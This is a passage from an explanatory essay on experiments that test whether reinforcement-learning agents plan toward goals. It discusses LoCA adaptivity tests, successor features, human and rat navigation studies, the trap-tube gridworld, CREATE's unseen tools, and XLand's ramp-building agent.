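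The first agent's zero LoCA regret does not come from fast learning. When van Seijen and colleagues slowed its learning rate tenfold, its regret from scratch rose to 78.79, but its LoCA regret was still zero. They also tested it on a version of the grid where an irrelevant random variable made the number of states five times larger. Its regret from scratch was then 32.98, slightly worse than Sarsa's 30.09 on the ordinary grid, but its LoCA regret was again zero. Comparing only how fast the two agents learned a single task would have missed the difference between them.

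### Why agents with models fail

An agent that has a model can still fail the test. Van Seijen and colleagues also tried models that predict several steps ahead on the assumption that the agent keeps behaving as it did in training. LoCA regret, in thousands, was 1.68 for a one-step model, 24.87 for a two-step model and 34.77 for a five-step model. When the agents learned from scratch, the five-step model was fastest and the one-step model slowest. The five-step model's long predictions summarise the old behaviour usefully, but for squares far from T1 they still include the old route and reward, and nothing in phase 2 corrects them.

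They then tested MuZero, a deep-learning agent that searches through possible futures with a learned model and had achieved state-of-the-art results on Atari games. The task was a version of Mountain Car, in which an underpowered cart must climb a hill. T1 was at the top, and T2 was at the bottom with the cart almost at rest. MuZero adapted faster than Sarsa, a model-free agent, with a best LoCA regret of 2.24 thousand compared with Sarsa's 7.30 thousand, but it still needed new experience away from T1.

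Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues argued in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) that a regret above zero is hard to interpret, because most learning methods will adapt once the agent can explore the whole world again in phase 3, and how fast they adapt depends partly on exploration and on how the agent represents what it sees. They therefore made the test pass or fail. To pass, the agent has to come close to the best possible average return in phase 1 and again in phase 2, in evaluations that start from points throughout the world. If it never masters task A, they make no judgement.

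In their gridworld, three similar model-based agents did about equally well in phase 1, but only one passed phase 2. The other two earned less than Sarsa because they mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing, while Sarsa kept going to T1 for its reward of 1. An agent that moves back and forth after a change may therefore have learned more about its environment than one that keeps taking the old route.

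Wan and colleagues also tested DreamerV2 and PlaNet, another deep model-based agent, on a simulated two-jointed arm with two targets. Neither adapted in phase 2. Both agents learn from a stored record of past experience, and they had trouble whether the experimenters kept or cleared it. With the record kept, DreamerV2's model continued to overestimate the reward at T1. With the record cleared, the model learned T1's new value but forgot the rewards everywhere else (catastrophic forgetting), because phase 2 provided no data from there.

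An agent designed to plan towards reward can ignore a door it has just used, because its model is out of date or no longer represents the rest of the map. Wan and colleagues did get a simpler agent to adapt on Mountain Car. Its model was linear, and learning about one situation affected its predictions for only a few others. A neural-network version of the same agent did not adapt well.

One remedy, used in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023), is to discard old experience only from the area that has changed. The paper also stresses that LoCA is an analytical tool, not a benchmark. It tests whether new information affects behaviour in places the agent hasn't recently visited, and doesn't test other abilities such as exploration. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) points out that LoCA also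 omits changes in the transitions (which states follow which), and proposes a harder version that includes them. Opening a door changes the transitions, and testing such changes matters because some agents can adapt to a new reward without planning.

### Recombining stored policies

Such an agent can use a successor representation, an idea that Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each state, it stores a prediction of how much time it will spend in every other state if it keeps following a certain policy, with later visits counting for less. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* gives the definition as

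M(s, s′) = expected value of Σ γᵗ × [1 if the agent is in s′ at time t, otherwise 0]

If R(s′) is the reward for being in state s′, the value of state s is the sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′) over all states s′. A model-free agent stores only this value. A successor-based agent stores the predictions M and the rewards R separately, so when a reward changes, it can recalculate the value with this one sum instead of simulating the path step by step.

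Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, extended this to an agent with several policies. Instead of predicting visits to states, the agent predicts how much it will encounter of certain features, such as food and water. These predictions are called successor features, written ψ, and a list of weights w says what each feature is currently worth. The agent then chooses its action by generalised policy improvement:

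π(s) = the action a with the highest value of ψᵢ(s, a) · w under any stored policy i

The agent makes this choice again in every state, so it can start with one policy and switch to another, and may take a route that none of its policies would have taken alone. Skill recombination is much more capable than the pigeons' chaining because the agent selects among old behaviours by what their outcomes are worth now. Such an agent could even pass an outcome devaluation test.

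Barreto and colleagues proved that if every stored value is within ε of its true value, the combined policy is worse than the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With exact values, it is at least as good as every policy in the library, but it may still fall short of the best possible policy. The method also assumes that only the rewards change. Under that assumption, a deep-learning version in *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) produced good policies for unseen tasks almost at once.

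### A new reward and a new door

Suppose an agent starts in a corridor with food six steps to the left and water three steps to the right. Food is worth 10 and water is worth 4. Reaching either one ends the episode, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The agent has already learned one policy for reaching the food and another for reaching the water. The corridor bends so that the last square before the water is next to the food, but a shut door separates them. A one-way gate stops an agent on that square from going back to the start.

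At the start, the left-hand policy has a successor feature of 0.9⁶ (0.53) for food, and the right-hand policy has one of 0.9³ (0.73) for water. Going left is therefore worth 5.31 and going right 2.92, so the agent goes left.

The experimenter now either makes the water worth 8 or opens the door, which puts the food three steps from the start. In both cases the agent spends many episodes on the square before the water and learns what has changed, then goes back to the start for the test. The table gives each agent's values for going left and right.

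| Change | Model-free agent | Successor-based agent | Model-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.31 and 2.92: left | 5.31 and 2.92: left | 5.31 and 2.92: left |
| Water becomes worth 8 | 5.31 and 2.92: left | 5.31 and 5.83: right | 5.31 and 5.83: right |
| Door to the food opens | 5.31 and 2.92: left | 5.31 and 2.92: left | 5.31 and 7.29: right |

When the water's value rises from 4 to 8, the successor-based agent multiplies its old prediction of 0.73 by the new value. It still goes left from the square next to the food, rather than following the right-hand policy everywhere, because going left from there is worth 9.00 and going all the way back to the water is worth 3.44.

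After the door opens, the agent has learned that the food is one step from the square beside the door. But it has had no chance to update its prediction at the start, which is still that going right leads to water and never to food. The values of food and water haven't changed either, so multiplying them by that prediction gives the old answer. The model-based agent combines the first two steps of the right-hand route with the new step through the door and finds that the food is three steps away.

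The successor-based agent needs a suitable policy in its library to adapt to a new reward. In van Seijen and colleagues' gridworld, an agent that had learned only task A would have predictions that lead to T1 from almost everywhere. It would probably still go to T1 after T1's value fell, because it would have no stored route from the middle to T2.

The agent could also pass the door test by replaying old experience between episodes. It would recall the step from the start to the first square, then the step to the second, and update its predictions for each until its prediction at the start reflected the new door. Passing therefore shows that the agent's choice at the start takes the new door into account, but not that the agent planned at the moment of choice. It still rules out an agent that only looks up its old predictions.

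### People and rats

People also find a new reward easier to use than a new connection. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, showed 58 people two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a different reward. In some games the experimenters then swapped the rewards, and in others they swapped the final pictures, so that each middle picture led to the other sequence's ending. The participants saw only the later parts of the changed sequences before rating the two opening pictures.

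Swapping the rewards and swapping the pictures each made the other opening picture the better one. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, researchers have traditionally taken success at either task as a sign of model-based learning. A model-based learner should do equally well at both, while a purely successor-based one should adjust only to the swapped rewards. Participants' preferences shifted more after the swapped rewards than after the swapped pictures, but they still shifted clearly more after the swapped pictures than in games where nothing changed. Participants also took longer to answer after the swapped pictures, which is consistent with some extra planning.

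In a second experiment, 88 people chose routes through the rooms of a castle. Their odds of switching their first choice were about 2.2 times as high after a change in rewards as after a change in connections.

People may do worse when connections change simply because connections are harder to learn than rewards. To test this, Momennejad and colleagues added a condition in which only a reward changed, but the change made a different turn best in a middle room. A successor-based learner should fail here too, because its prediction at the entrance assumes the old turn. People did about as badly as they did with changed connections, which counts against the idea that connections are just harder to learn. The best-fitting model combined successor-based and model-based learning. How people acquire successor-based predictions is still unknown, according to *Trial-by-trial learning of successor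 representations in human behavior*.

De Cothi, Nyberg and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation*, compared nine rats and 18 people in the same maze, which the people explored in virtual reality. The maze was a 10-by-10 grid of sections with a hidden goal that never moved. The experimenters removed sections to create impassable gaps and changed the layout every ten trials, 25 times in all. Simulated agents of all three kinds faced the same layouts.

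The successor-based agent best matched the choices made on 70 per cent of human trials and 60 per cent of rat trials. The model-free agent was the worst match for both species. The model-based agent reached the goal most often, but people and rats took different routes from it. In the first five trials in a new layout, however, people's paths were closer to the model-based agent's.

This is weaker evidence than the castle experiment. De Cothi and colleagues chose each agent's learning rate and discount factor to fit each person's or rat's behaviour, so the comparison shows which explanation fits best afterwards but doesn't test predictions made in advance. The people and rats also had to discover each new layout by walking through it. Even the model-based agents sometimes chose poor routes at first, because their model still described the old layout.

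### Testing an agent with a newly opened door

A new passage is a better test than a new reward of whether an agent does more than recombine skills, provided the agent has been shown where the passage leads. This is because a new passage distinguishes planning from a good library of stored policies, while a new reward only distinguishes model-free agents from the other two kinds.

We can adapt the LoCA phases to the maze in which the practised route takes 14 steps and a door on the direct line shortens it to 6. We would add a small room on the near side of the door, with a one-way gate at its entrance and a coin inside. The coin is four steps from the start, is worth 0.3, and ends the episode. Without it, an agent that entered the room during training would be trapped with nothing to gain, and would learn to avoid the place where the door will open.

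In training, the door stays shut and the agent starts sometimes inside the room and sometimes outside. With γ at 0.95, the goal is worth 0.49 from the usual start and the coin 0.24, so a trained agent should take the long route north to the goal. Then we open the door and start every episode inside the room until the agent reliably walks through the door to the goal. We then freeze the weights and put the agent back at the usual start. The route east through the door is now worth 0.74, so a planner should take it, while a model-free agent or a successor-based agent without replay should still go north.

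A neural network could also go east out of habit. It has just spent many episodes walking east to the door, and this habit may spread to the start because the same weights control its behaviour in both places. To check for this, we would train copies of the agent with a decoy door that leads to a second coin, worth 0.4, at the same distance as the real goal. These copies would get the same practice at walking east, but the second coin is worth only 0.29 from the start, so a planner should still go north. If the copies go east too, the original result is weak evidence of planning. Another group should spend the same number of episodes in the room with the door shut, to show how much of the old route the agent forgets.

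If the agent goes north, we would test the frozen network twice more, once beside the open door and once partway along the old route. Failure in either place suggests forgetting, as in DreamerV2. If it succeeds in both, it knows the two routes but didn't use what it knows about the door when it chose a route at the start. That is only weak evidence that it has no goal, since MuZero, which was designed to plan for reward, has a similar difficulty. If the agent goes east while the decoy copies go north, that is much stronger evidence against simple skill recombination.

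This version isn't a zero-shot test, because the agent's weights change while it learns about the door. If the agent has a memory, we could freeze its weights before opening the door, let it walk through once, and return it to the start with its memory intact. Weight updates then couldn't explain a turn to the east, but the agent would have to remember the door and work out from a single visit that it shortens the route.

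## Tools the agent has never seen: the trap-tube gridworld and CREATE

After going through a newly opened door once, an agent has experience of what the door does, but it has no such experience of an unfamiliar tool. In the trap-tube gridworld, the agent has to recognise an altered tool for itself, while in the physics game CREATE, it gets information from recordings of what each new tool does.

### The trap tube in animals

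Visalberghi and Limongelli used the trap-tube task with capuchin monkeys in 1994. Food lies out of reach inside a transparent tube, next to a trap in the middle. The animal can use a stick that fits into the tube to push the food away from the trap and within reach. If it pushes the other way, the food falls into the trap.

An animal can succeed by understanding the trap or by learning to push away from anything that looks like one. To find out which, experimenters turned the tube upside down so that the trap no longer worked. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* (Wenke, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results as showing that most chimpanzees, capuchins and New Caledonian crows seemed to rely on how the trap looked, because those that had learned the task kept avoiding the trap after it became harmless.

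If an animal keeps its routine once the trap is harmless, that is weaker evidence against understanding than it seems. The food now comes out whichever way the animal pushes it, so even an animal that understood the trap would have no reason to change.

A more informative version blocks the ends of the tube, so the food can only leave through a hole that leads down to an exit. An animal that keeps food away from every hole will fail. A few chimpanzees and crows solved this version. In another, stickers covered the traps and barriers, and the animal had to treat each sticker as a symbol for the object behind it. Amanda Seed and her colleagues think these tests measure perceptual, structural and symbolic knowledge, in increasing order of abstraction.

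### One puzzle in a 12-by-12 grid

Wenke and colleagues turned the task into a gridworld of 12 by 12 squares. The food sits in an enclosure with tube walls on two opposite sides, a trap on the third side and an exit on the fourth. The food can pass through the exit but the agent can't, so the agent has to use a movable tool to reach the food. At each step, the agent chooses a direction to move and a direction to grasp. If it grasps an adjacent tool, the tool moves with it. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the food within 50 steps.

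The agent sees the whole grid as coloured squares. The researchers changed the base puzzle in three ways:

- The perceptual variation changes the layout, including the positions of the tool, agent, food, trap and exit, and the size of the tube.
- The structural variation changes the colours of the tool, trap, tube, exit and ground. The agent and the food keep their colours.
- The symbolic variation swaps the properties of the tool with those of another object, so that what used to look like a wall, for example, now works as the tool.

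These names don't match the animal tests well. An animal shows structural knowledge when it works out what a hole or barrier does in a new arrangement, but the gridworld's structural variation changes only the colours, not how the objects work.

In their first experiment, Wenke and colleagues trained agents on only the base puzzle, using PPO, the model-free method from the NovGrid demonstration. Plain PPO failed to solve the puzzle in all five runs, probably because the agent almost never reached the food by chance. With a curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for reaching situations it predicts badly, PPO solved the puzzle in all five runs, after about 102,000 episodes on average. But these agents failed every variation, except when the random changes reproduced the base puzzle exactly.

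The base puzzle never changed, and the network had a memory and received its own previous action as an input. It could therefore have learned the solution as a fixed series of moves, without using the picture much. The experimenters could check this by blanking out the picture after the first step. If the agent still solved the puzzle, we would learn little about its goals from its failure in a different layout.

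The failure on new colours could also come from perception. The ground fills most of the 144 squares, so changing its colour alters most of the network's input, even though the solution stays the same. A nearest-neighbour predictor that compares colours square by square would rate a recoloured copy of the base puzzle as less familiar than a very different puzzle in the old colours. An agent that pursues the food but can no longer recognise the tool would fail as badly as one with only a memorised routine.

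A simple control is to keep the new colours but leave the food unenclosed. If the agent fails to walk to the food, its problem is far broader than tool use. If it walks straight to the food but ignores the tool when the food is enclosed, trouble perceiving the food or the ground probably doesn't explain the failure, though the agent may still not recognise the tool.

### Training on mixed variations

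In the second experiment, Wenke and colleagues trained agents on puzzles that combined all three kinds of change. The table gives the average share of puzzles solved over five runs, measured when overall performance peaked during training.

| Changes in the test puzzles | PPO | PPO with curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptual | 0% | 2% |
| Structural | 0% | 0% |
| Symbolic | 35.5% | 40.2% |
| Perceptual and structural | 0% | 0% |
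| Perceptual and symbolic | 7% | 29.7% |
| Structural and symbolic | 19.4% | 33.1% |
| All three | 4.4% | 24.4% |

There are simpler explanations for the agents' scores on the most abstract variation than that they found it the easiest. The four objects that can trade properties with the tool include the tool itself, and that trade changes nothing. If the program picks each of the four equally often, a quarter of the purely symbolic puzzles are the same as the base puzzle, and an agent that could solve only the base puzzle would score 25 per cent.

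That doesn't explain why adding a symbolic change to a perceptual one raised success from 2 per cent to 29.7 per cent, and Wenke and colleagues don't explain it either. The swap may often have made the puzzle easier. If the tool trades places with part of the enclosure, one side of the enclosure becomes movable, and the agent may be able to drag it away and walk to the food. Every set of puzzles with a symbolic change had a higher success rate than every set without one, which fits this explanation. If the explanation is right, the 40 per cent is weak evidence that the agents had learned to treat any object as a possible tool.

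The structural variation may also have been unfair to the agent. Wenke and colleagues point out that when every colour is new, the agent may be able to tell the trap from the exit only by trying them. It would have to remember what it tried earlier in the episode, and it had 50 steps to experiment and solve the puzzle. A score of zero could mean that the agent never learned to experiment, whatever its goal.

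Neither experiment withholds an affordance, because the agents could use a tool throughout training. To adapt the puzzle, we could keep the tool fixed to the floor until the test, and vary colours and layouts during training so that the agent learns they don't matter. The agent would also need some sign that the tool can now move, as with any change to a familiar rule.

### How CREATE turns recordings into a representation

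In *Generalization to New Actions in Reinforcement Learning*, Jain, Szot and Lim (2020) give the agent evidence about new tools before it chooses among them. Their main test world, CREATE (Chain REAction Tool Environment), is a two-dimensional physics game in which the agent places tools to guide a red ball to a goal. In the "Push" task, for instance, the agent has to redirect a falling blue ball so that it knocks the red ball to the goal. CREATE has 12 tasks and 2,111 tools, including ramps, trampolines, cannons, fans and conveyor belts in various sizes and at various angles.

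Before training on the tasks, Jain and colleagues turn each tool into a list of numbers:

1. A script launches a test ball at the tool 1,024 times, from different positions and angles and at different speeds. It records seven points along the ball's path each time.
2. An encoder network processes each path, averages the results over all the tool's recordings, and produces the tool's representation, c, which is a list of 128 numbers.
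3. A decoder network receives c, a second code z for one particular recording, and the ball's starting position. It tries to reconstruct the rest of the ball's path.
4. Training adjusts both networks to reconstruct the recordings of the training tools as accurately as possible.

The quantity they maximise for each tool is, on average over the encoder's possible codes,

Σ [log p(path | z, c) − penalty(z)] − penalty(c)

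where the sum covers the tool's recordings. The first term is higher when the decoder gives the recorded path a higher probability. The penalties measure how far each code's distribution strays from a preset or predicted one, which discourages the encoder from storing more detail than it needs.

Every reconstruction for a tool uses the same c, so reconstructions improve when the encoder puts what the recordings share into c. For a cannon, which catches the ball and fires it in a fixed direction, that would include the direction. Jain and colleagues compared this encoder with a simpler one that learns from each path separately and averages the codes afterwards. The simpler encoder was worse at grouping unseen tools of the same class, and policies that used it succeeded less often with both familiar and unseen tools.

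For a new tool, the experimenters feed recordings of the tool to the trained encoder and get a new c, without changing any weights. Performance was almost the same with an encoder that had also trained on the test tools, so the ordinary encoder handled unseen recordings well.

### How the policy scores a new tool

An ordinary policy network has one output for each tool, so a new tool has no output of its own. Jain and colleagues avoid this by using the same scoring network for every tool. It receives a summary of the current screen and the tool's c, and returns one score, u. The policy then chooses tool i from the set on offer, A, with probability

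π(i | s, A) = exp(uᵢ) / Σ exp(uⱼ)

where the sum covers every tool in A.

Suppose a ramp scores 2, a bucket 1 and a ball 0. The policy chooses the ramp about 67 per cent of the time, the bucket 24 per cent and the ball 9 per cent. If we add a fan that the policy has never used, and its c gives it a score of 3, the policy has a 64 per cent chance of choosing the fan the first time it appears.

A separate network decides where to put the tool. In the standard version, it receives the screen image but not the policy's choice of tool. Jain and colleagues also tried giving it the chosen tool and found little difference in success. This weakly suggests that the agents weren't predicting in detail what each tool would do in each place, since a ramp and a fan often need to go in different places to have the same effect.

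They trained the policy with PPO on about half of the tools. To keep it from relying on the same few tools, they offered only a random selection of the training tools in each episode and added a bonus for varied choices. They used another quarter of the tools to choose the settings and the best version of the policy, and the last quarter for the final test.

### Results on familiar and unseen tools

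Jain and colleagues averaged the results over 5,000 test episodes and five training seeds. The full method had the highest success on unseen tools in all three main CREATE tasks, and it did well with both familiar and unseen tools in most of the 12 CREATE tasks. On Push, a policy trained from scratch with the new tools needed about 3 million steps to match the full method's pretrained policy, which had no training with them. An ordinary policy pretrained on the old tools still needed more than a million steps of training with the new ones.

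The researchers then removed each of the two training measures in turn. When the policy had all the training tools in every episode, instead of a changing selection, it did better on those tools but generalised poorly to new ones. Removing the bonus for varied choices usually lowered success on both training tools and new ones.

One comparison method is very close to a data-similarity prediction. It trains an ordinary policy on a fixed set of tools. The policy picks a familiar tool, and the method replaces it with the unseen tool whose c is nearest. The method did well in training but poorly at test.

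One of the study's other test worlds, a 9-by-9 gridworld, helps to explain why. Each action there is a fixed series of five moves, and the agent has to get past a wall of lava with one gap in it. If the agent starts in the top-left corner and lava fills the third column except for the top square, the series right, right, right, down, down takes it safely through the gap. The series right, right, down, right, down ends on the same square and differs from the first on only one square, which is lava. A method that compares actions only by overall similarity may well substitute the second series for the first.

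This method's failure is evidence against choosing tools by overall similarity, but much weaker evidence against data-similarity predictions in general. The scoring network can also work by similarity if it has learned which features of a tool matter in which situations. If a conveyor belt sends the ball to the right, as a ramp that worked in many training puzzles did, the network may give the belt a high score without predicting where the ball will end up.

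### Similarity as a measured variable

Most of the unseen tools in the main tests belonged to familiar classes and differed mainly in angle. Jain and colleagues also ran a harder test that withheld whole classes of tools. They trained the agent on ramps, trampolines, balls, see-saws, cannons and buckets, then tested it on fans, funnels, conveyor belts, triangles and levers. Success was lower than with new tools from familiar classes, but still reasonable on all three tasks.

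However, the researchers selected the best version of the policy using tools from the same classes as the test tools. The policy never trained with fans, but its performance with them could influence which version the researchers kept. A withheld-affordance experiment should select the policy using only familiar classes, so that fans don't affect any decision before the test.

The class names may also exaggerate how new the tools are. The encoder's recordings contain only the ball's path, so a triangle that deflects the ball the same way as a ramp should have a similar c. A similar test went badly in Shape Stacking, where the agent builds towers from blocks and the recordings were pictures of each shape. Jain and colleagues suggest that the policy hadn't seen enough kinds of shape in training.

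They then varied the minimum difference between each test tool and the most similar training tool, measured either by angle or by the straight-line distance between the tools' 128-number representations. They also varied the share of available tools that were new. Success fell gradually as the differences or the share of new tools increased. The encoder in these tests had already learned from recordings of all the tools, so the decline probably reflects how the policy handled new representations more than how well the encoder handled new recordings.

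A gradual decline fits the data-similarity explanation well, but an agent with a goal could also show one if it had a poorer understanding of the more unusual tools. To separate the explanations, an experimenter would need to vary a tool's usefulness independently of its similarity to the training tools.

Suppose that in one puzzle the trained agent nearly always uses a cannon that fires the ball to the right. At test, we replace that cannon with two tools the agent has never seen. One is the same cannon at a slightly different angle, which fires the ball into a wall. The other is a fan, which blows the ball to the goal. The new cannon's representation is at a distance of 1 from the original cannon's, and the fan's is at a distance of 3.

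A simple data-similarity rule could halve a tool's weight for every unit of distance. If the new cannon has a weight of 1/2 and the fan 1/8, their probabilities are 80 and 20 per cent. A goal predictor that assumes the agent understands both tools might give the fan 90 per cent and the cannon 10 per cent. The odds are then 4.5 to 1 in favour of the goal explanation if the agent chooses the fan, and 8 to 1 in favour of data similarity if it chooses the cannon.

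The experimenter should set the halving distance using familiar classes of tools before the test. The comparison would be more demanding with many pairs of tools, including unusual tools that are useless and nearly familiar tools that are useful. The data-similarity prediction should also have a stronger version that learns from the training record which tools the agent preferred on which screens. It could receive the same 128 numbers as the agent, so neither prediction would depend on a guess about how similar two tools are in the network's input.

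### What the agent knows about the fan

The trap-tube agent practised on one puzzle and got no separate information about altered objects. The CREATE agent practised with about a thousand tools in changing selections, and got a summary of what each new tool does. Given these differences, it isn't surprising that the trap-tube agent failed when its puzzle changed, while the CREATE agent often succeeded with new tools. Attributing a goal to the CREATE agent but not to the trap-tube agent would mostly reflect how their designers trained them.

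We should expect an agent that has learned to select tools to succeed in CREATE. It can score each tool by how the tool's recorded effects relate to the situation on the screen, as it did in every training episode. Although a new tool's recorded effects are new to the agent, it has already practised choosing among unfamiliar tools, much as Banino and colleagues' grid-cell agent had practised going through newly opened doors.

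A harder test would require the agent to use a new tool in a new way. Suppose all the training tools have to touch the ball, and we introduce a fan that can push it from a distance. We then build a puzzle in which the ball passes through an area where tools can't go, and only a fan beside that area can turn it towards the goal. In the standard version of the CREATE agent, the placement network doesn't receive the policy's choice of tool, so it will tend to put the fan where it would put a ramp. The test would be fairer with the version whose placement network does receive that choice.

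CREATE does have one major advantage for such a test, because its decoder can partly check whether the agent has the information it needs. We can give the decoder the fan's c and the ball's starting position and see whether it predicts the right path. Some of the failures Jain and colleagues describe involved the agent getting a conveyor belt's direction wrong, and this check might reveal such a mistake before the test. A correct prediction would mean that c contains the necessary information, though the policy might still be unable to use it.

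Recordings take time to make and process, and later work has looked for ways to learn from fewer. With only a few recordings, c may be inaccurate. The encoder produces a range of possible values for c, but the policy receives only the average, so it has no direct way to distinguish a tool with many recordings from one with few. A planner that accounted for the number of recordings might sensibly avoid the fan when there were few, but this policy can't make that adjustment.

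An experimenter could offer the agent the same fan twice, once with a c based on 10 recordings and once with a c based on all 1,024. If the agent uses the fan only in the second case, a lack of information probably explains why it didn't in the first. If it uses the fan in neither case, even though the decoder predicts the fan's effect correctly and the agent can use the fan in a simpler puzzle, that is much better evidence against the goal explanation.

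## Ramp building in DeepMind's XLand

CREATE's designers gave the agent recordings of what each unfamiliar tool did. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that had no such recordings and seemed to find a new use for a familiar object. The agent reached a high ledge by throwing a slab there and walking up it, although no training task had started with the target out of reach.

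### Worlds, goals and training

DeepMind trained its agents in XLand, a set of 3D worlds with simulated physics. A program lays out floor tiles at up to six heights, joins some of them with ramps, and scatters cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs in three colours. Players can pick up and throw these objects, and each player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds and the tagging gadget removes an object or another player for three seconds.

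A goal in XLand is a logical formula built from four relations: near, on, see and hold. One formula might mean "hold the purple sphere while near the yellow sphere, or see the opponent". Each episode lasts 900 steps (two minutes), and the agent earns a point for every step on which its formula is true. The agent sees the formula and a first-person image but not its reward, so it has to judge from the image whether it has succeeded.

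The researchers trained five generations of agents by reinforcement learning, without human demonstrations. The first generation started from scratch, and each later one began by partly imitating the best agent of the previous generation. The program kept changing the training tasks, dropping those that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. In the first two generations, an agent earned reward for alternately making its formula true and false, which gave it a lot of practice at rearranging objects.

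Stooke and colleagues wrote 42 test tasks by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag, and kept them out of training. The agent earned at least some reward on 36 of them.

In XLand, the formula specifies the supposed goal before anyone sees the behaviour, which is a clear advantage for a withheld-affordance experiment. The formula also directs what the agent does. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers swapped it for another partway through an episode, which never happened in training. The agent then scored almost exactly as well as one whose memory they had wiped at the swap. The network's design helps, because the part that stores the episode's history never receives the formula and so has no old goal to carry over. Like Banino and colleagues' stored goal code, this result is stronger evidence about what sets the agent's destination than about how it finds a way there.

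### What training ruled out

The world generator treats the largest connected stretch of floor as the playable area. It places the objects there and ensures that everything in the formula starts there too. Stooke and colleagues conclude that a target could not *initially* be out of reach in training.

Even with that guarantee, a world could contain other areas of floor that no ramp led to, and another player could presumably throw the target onto one of them mid-episode. The researchers also found a task in the automatically generated test set in which a rare physics bug had put the target outside the reachable area. A similar process produced the training tasks, though the filter for tasks that were too hard would usually have rejected such a case.

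More importantly, the generator removed the need for a makeshift ramp but left agents free to build one. Training included slabs, ledges and freeze gadgets. If a slab happened to land against a ledge, an agent could walk up it instead of going to the permanent ramp. The last generation alone trained for at least 120 billion steps, or about 133 million episodes, so an accident that occurred once in a million episodes would have happened about 130 times.

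A few such accidents may have taught the agent nothing, but an affordance is withheld only if there were none. Stooke and colleagues argue from the rules of the generator instead of counting makeshift ramps in the training record. XLand therefore withheld a kind of problem and probably, but not certainly, withheld the solution.

### One slab on a ledge

The paper describes one episode in detail, in which the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on a higher floor and there is no ramp. The agent first moves around the block below the pyramid, then starts throwing objects about. After about five seconds, a slab comes to rest partly supported by the upper floor, and the agent freezes it. Soon the pyramid is in view with the slab sloping up towards it, and the agent's estimate of future reward rises sharply. It walks up the slab and reaches the pyramid.

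Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or because it had learned to move things around when it didn't know what to do. Either way, before the slab landed, the agent did not intend to build a ramp. The researchers still think the jump in estimated reward suggests the agent understood it had found a solution. However, a slope leading up to a visible target must have come shortly before reward in many training episodes, so the estimate should rise when the agent sees one, whether or not it understands how the slope got there.

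The agent's use of the freeze gadget is better evidence of purpose, because it froze the right object at the right time. But one well-timed freeze could be luck or a habit of freezing things that are about to slide. We would need to know how often the agent freezes slabs that don't lead anywhere.

### Kokotajlo's question

In July 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked about this result in a LessWrong post, *Did they or didn't they learn tool use?* He found the ramps the most impressive part of the work, but wasn't sure whether the result was real or cherry-picked. DeepMind's video showed agents reaching inaccessible places several times, using ramps and other methods. But the paper reports that the agent never earned any reward on "Tool Use Climb 1", a hand-written task in which it must use objects to reach a target on a higher floor. Kokotajlo wondered whether this was a typo, because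 a chart in DeepMind's blog post seemed to show some reward on a tool-use task.

Someone replied that, according to a passage about failed tasks, the agent sometimes built one ramp but failed when it had to build several to climb multiple floors. They guessed that this explained the zero, and Kokotajlo thanked them for finding something he had missed.

The guess is reasonable but doesn't fully fit the paper. The description of Tool Use Climb 1 mentions only "a higher floor", not several ramps. The passage on failures also lists "gap tasks", where the target is across a chasm, but the table shows some reward for the smaller of two gaps and none for the larger.

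The videos and the zero could also both be accurate if success was rare. A task counts as rewarded if the agent *ever* earned a point on it. If the agent builds a usable ramp in 1 per cent of episodes, a batch of 100 episodes has a 37 per cent chance of containing no success, and another batch could easily include one to show on video. The table doesn't give the number of episodes behind each mark, and the account of the slab doesn't give the number of earlier attempts.

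Average reward wouldn't show the rate either. An agent that averages 300 points might reach the target almost immediately in only a third of its episodes, or after 600 steps in every episode.

### Means, accident or recombination

There are three main explanations for the ramp:

- The agent used it as a means to the goal. It moved the slab to the ledge because it expected the slab to give it a way up.
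- It was an accident. The agent threw objects about until one landed usefully, then climbed the slope because it had always climbed slopes to reach targets.
- It was skill recombination. Many training goals asked for one object to be near another, so the agent had a habit of bringing objects to the target. It had also learned to climb slopes, and the first habit happened to create the conditions for the second, much as Epstein's pigeons pushed the box towards the banana and then climbed it.

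Another of Stooke and colleagues' examples makes it more plausible that the agent built the ramp by accident. The agent had to place a purple cube near both a black cube and a yellow one, while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It shuffled the cubes for most of a minute until they happened to be in the right places, then left them alone. Stopping there shows that it responded to the goal, but there is little sign that it worked out the arrangement first. It could have found a ramp in the same way.

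The failure to build several ramps is also modest evidence that the single ramps were accidental. If a usable ramp appears by chance in 5 per cent of episodes, two in a row should appear in roughly 0.25 per cent, which a short test would probably miss. An agent that builds single ramps on purpose half the time should manage two in about 25 per cent of episodes. But frozen slabs come loose after five seconds, so even a good planner might have trouble on the second floor.

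The agent's failure at the chasm is less informative. It walked in and got stuck because no training world had contained a hole without a way out. A nearest-neighbour imitator would make the same mistake, and so would a planner that had learned from those worlds that every drop has an exit.

### Control tasks and rates

We could distinguish the explanations by putting the agent halfway between two ledges, with slabs within reach, and recording where it puts the slabs and which ones it freezes. The table gives the predictions for three worlds.

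| World | Means to the goal | Accident | Recombination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical ledges, with the target on the left one | Left | No preference | Left |
| The target's ledge, on the left, is too high for a slab, but a lower ledge on the right has a walkway up to it | Right | No preference | Left |
| The same two ledges without the walkway, so a ramp is useless | Neither | No preference | Left |

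The world with the walkway is the most informative, because only an agent that uses the slab as a means should carry it away from the target. The world with the useless ramp is harder to score, because XLand has no penalty for throwing things and a planner that sees no route might experiment anyway. It should still have less reason to freeze a slab against the lower ledge than it had when the walkway was there.

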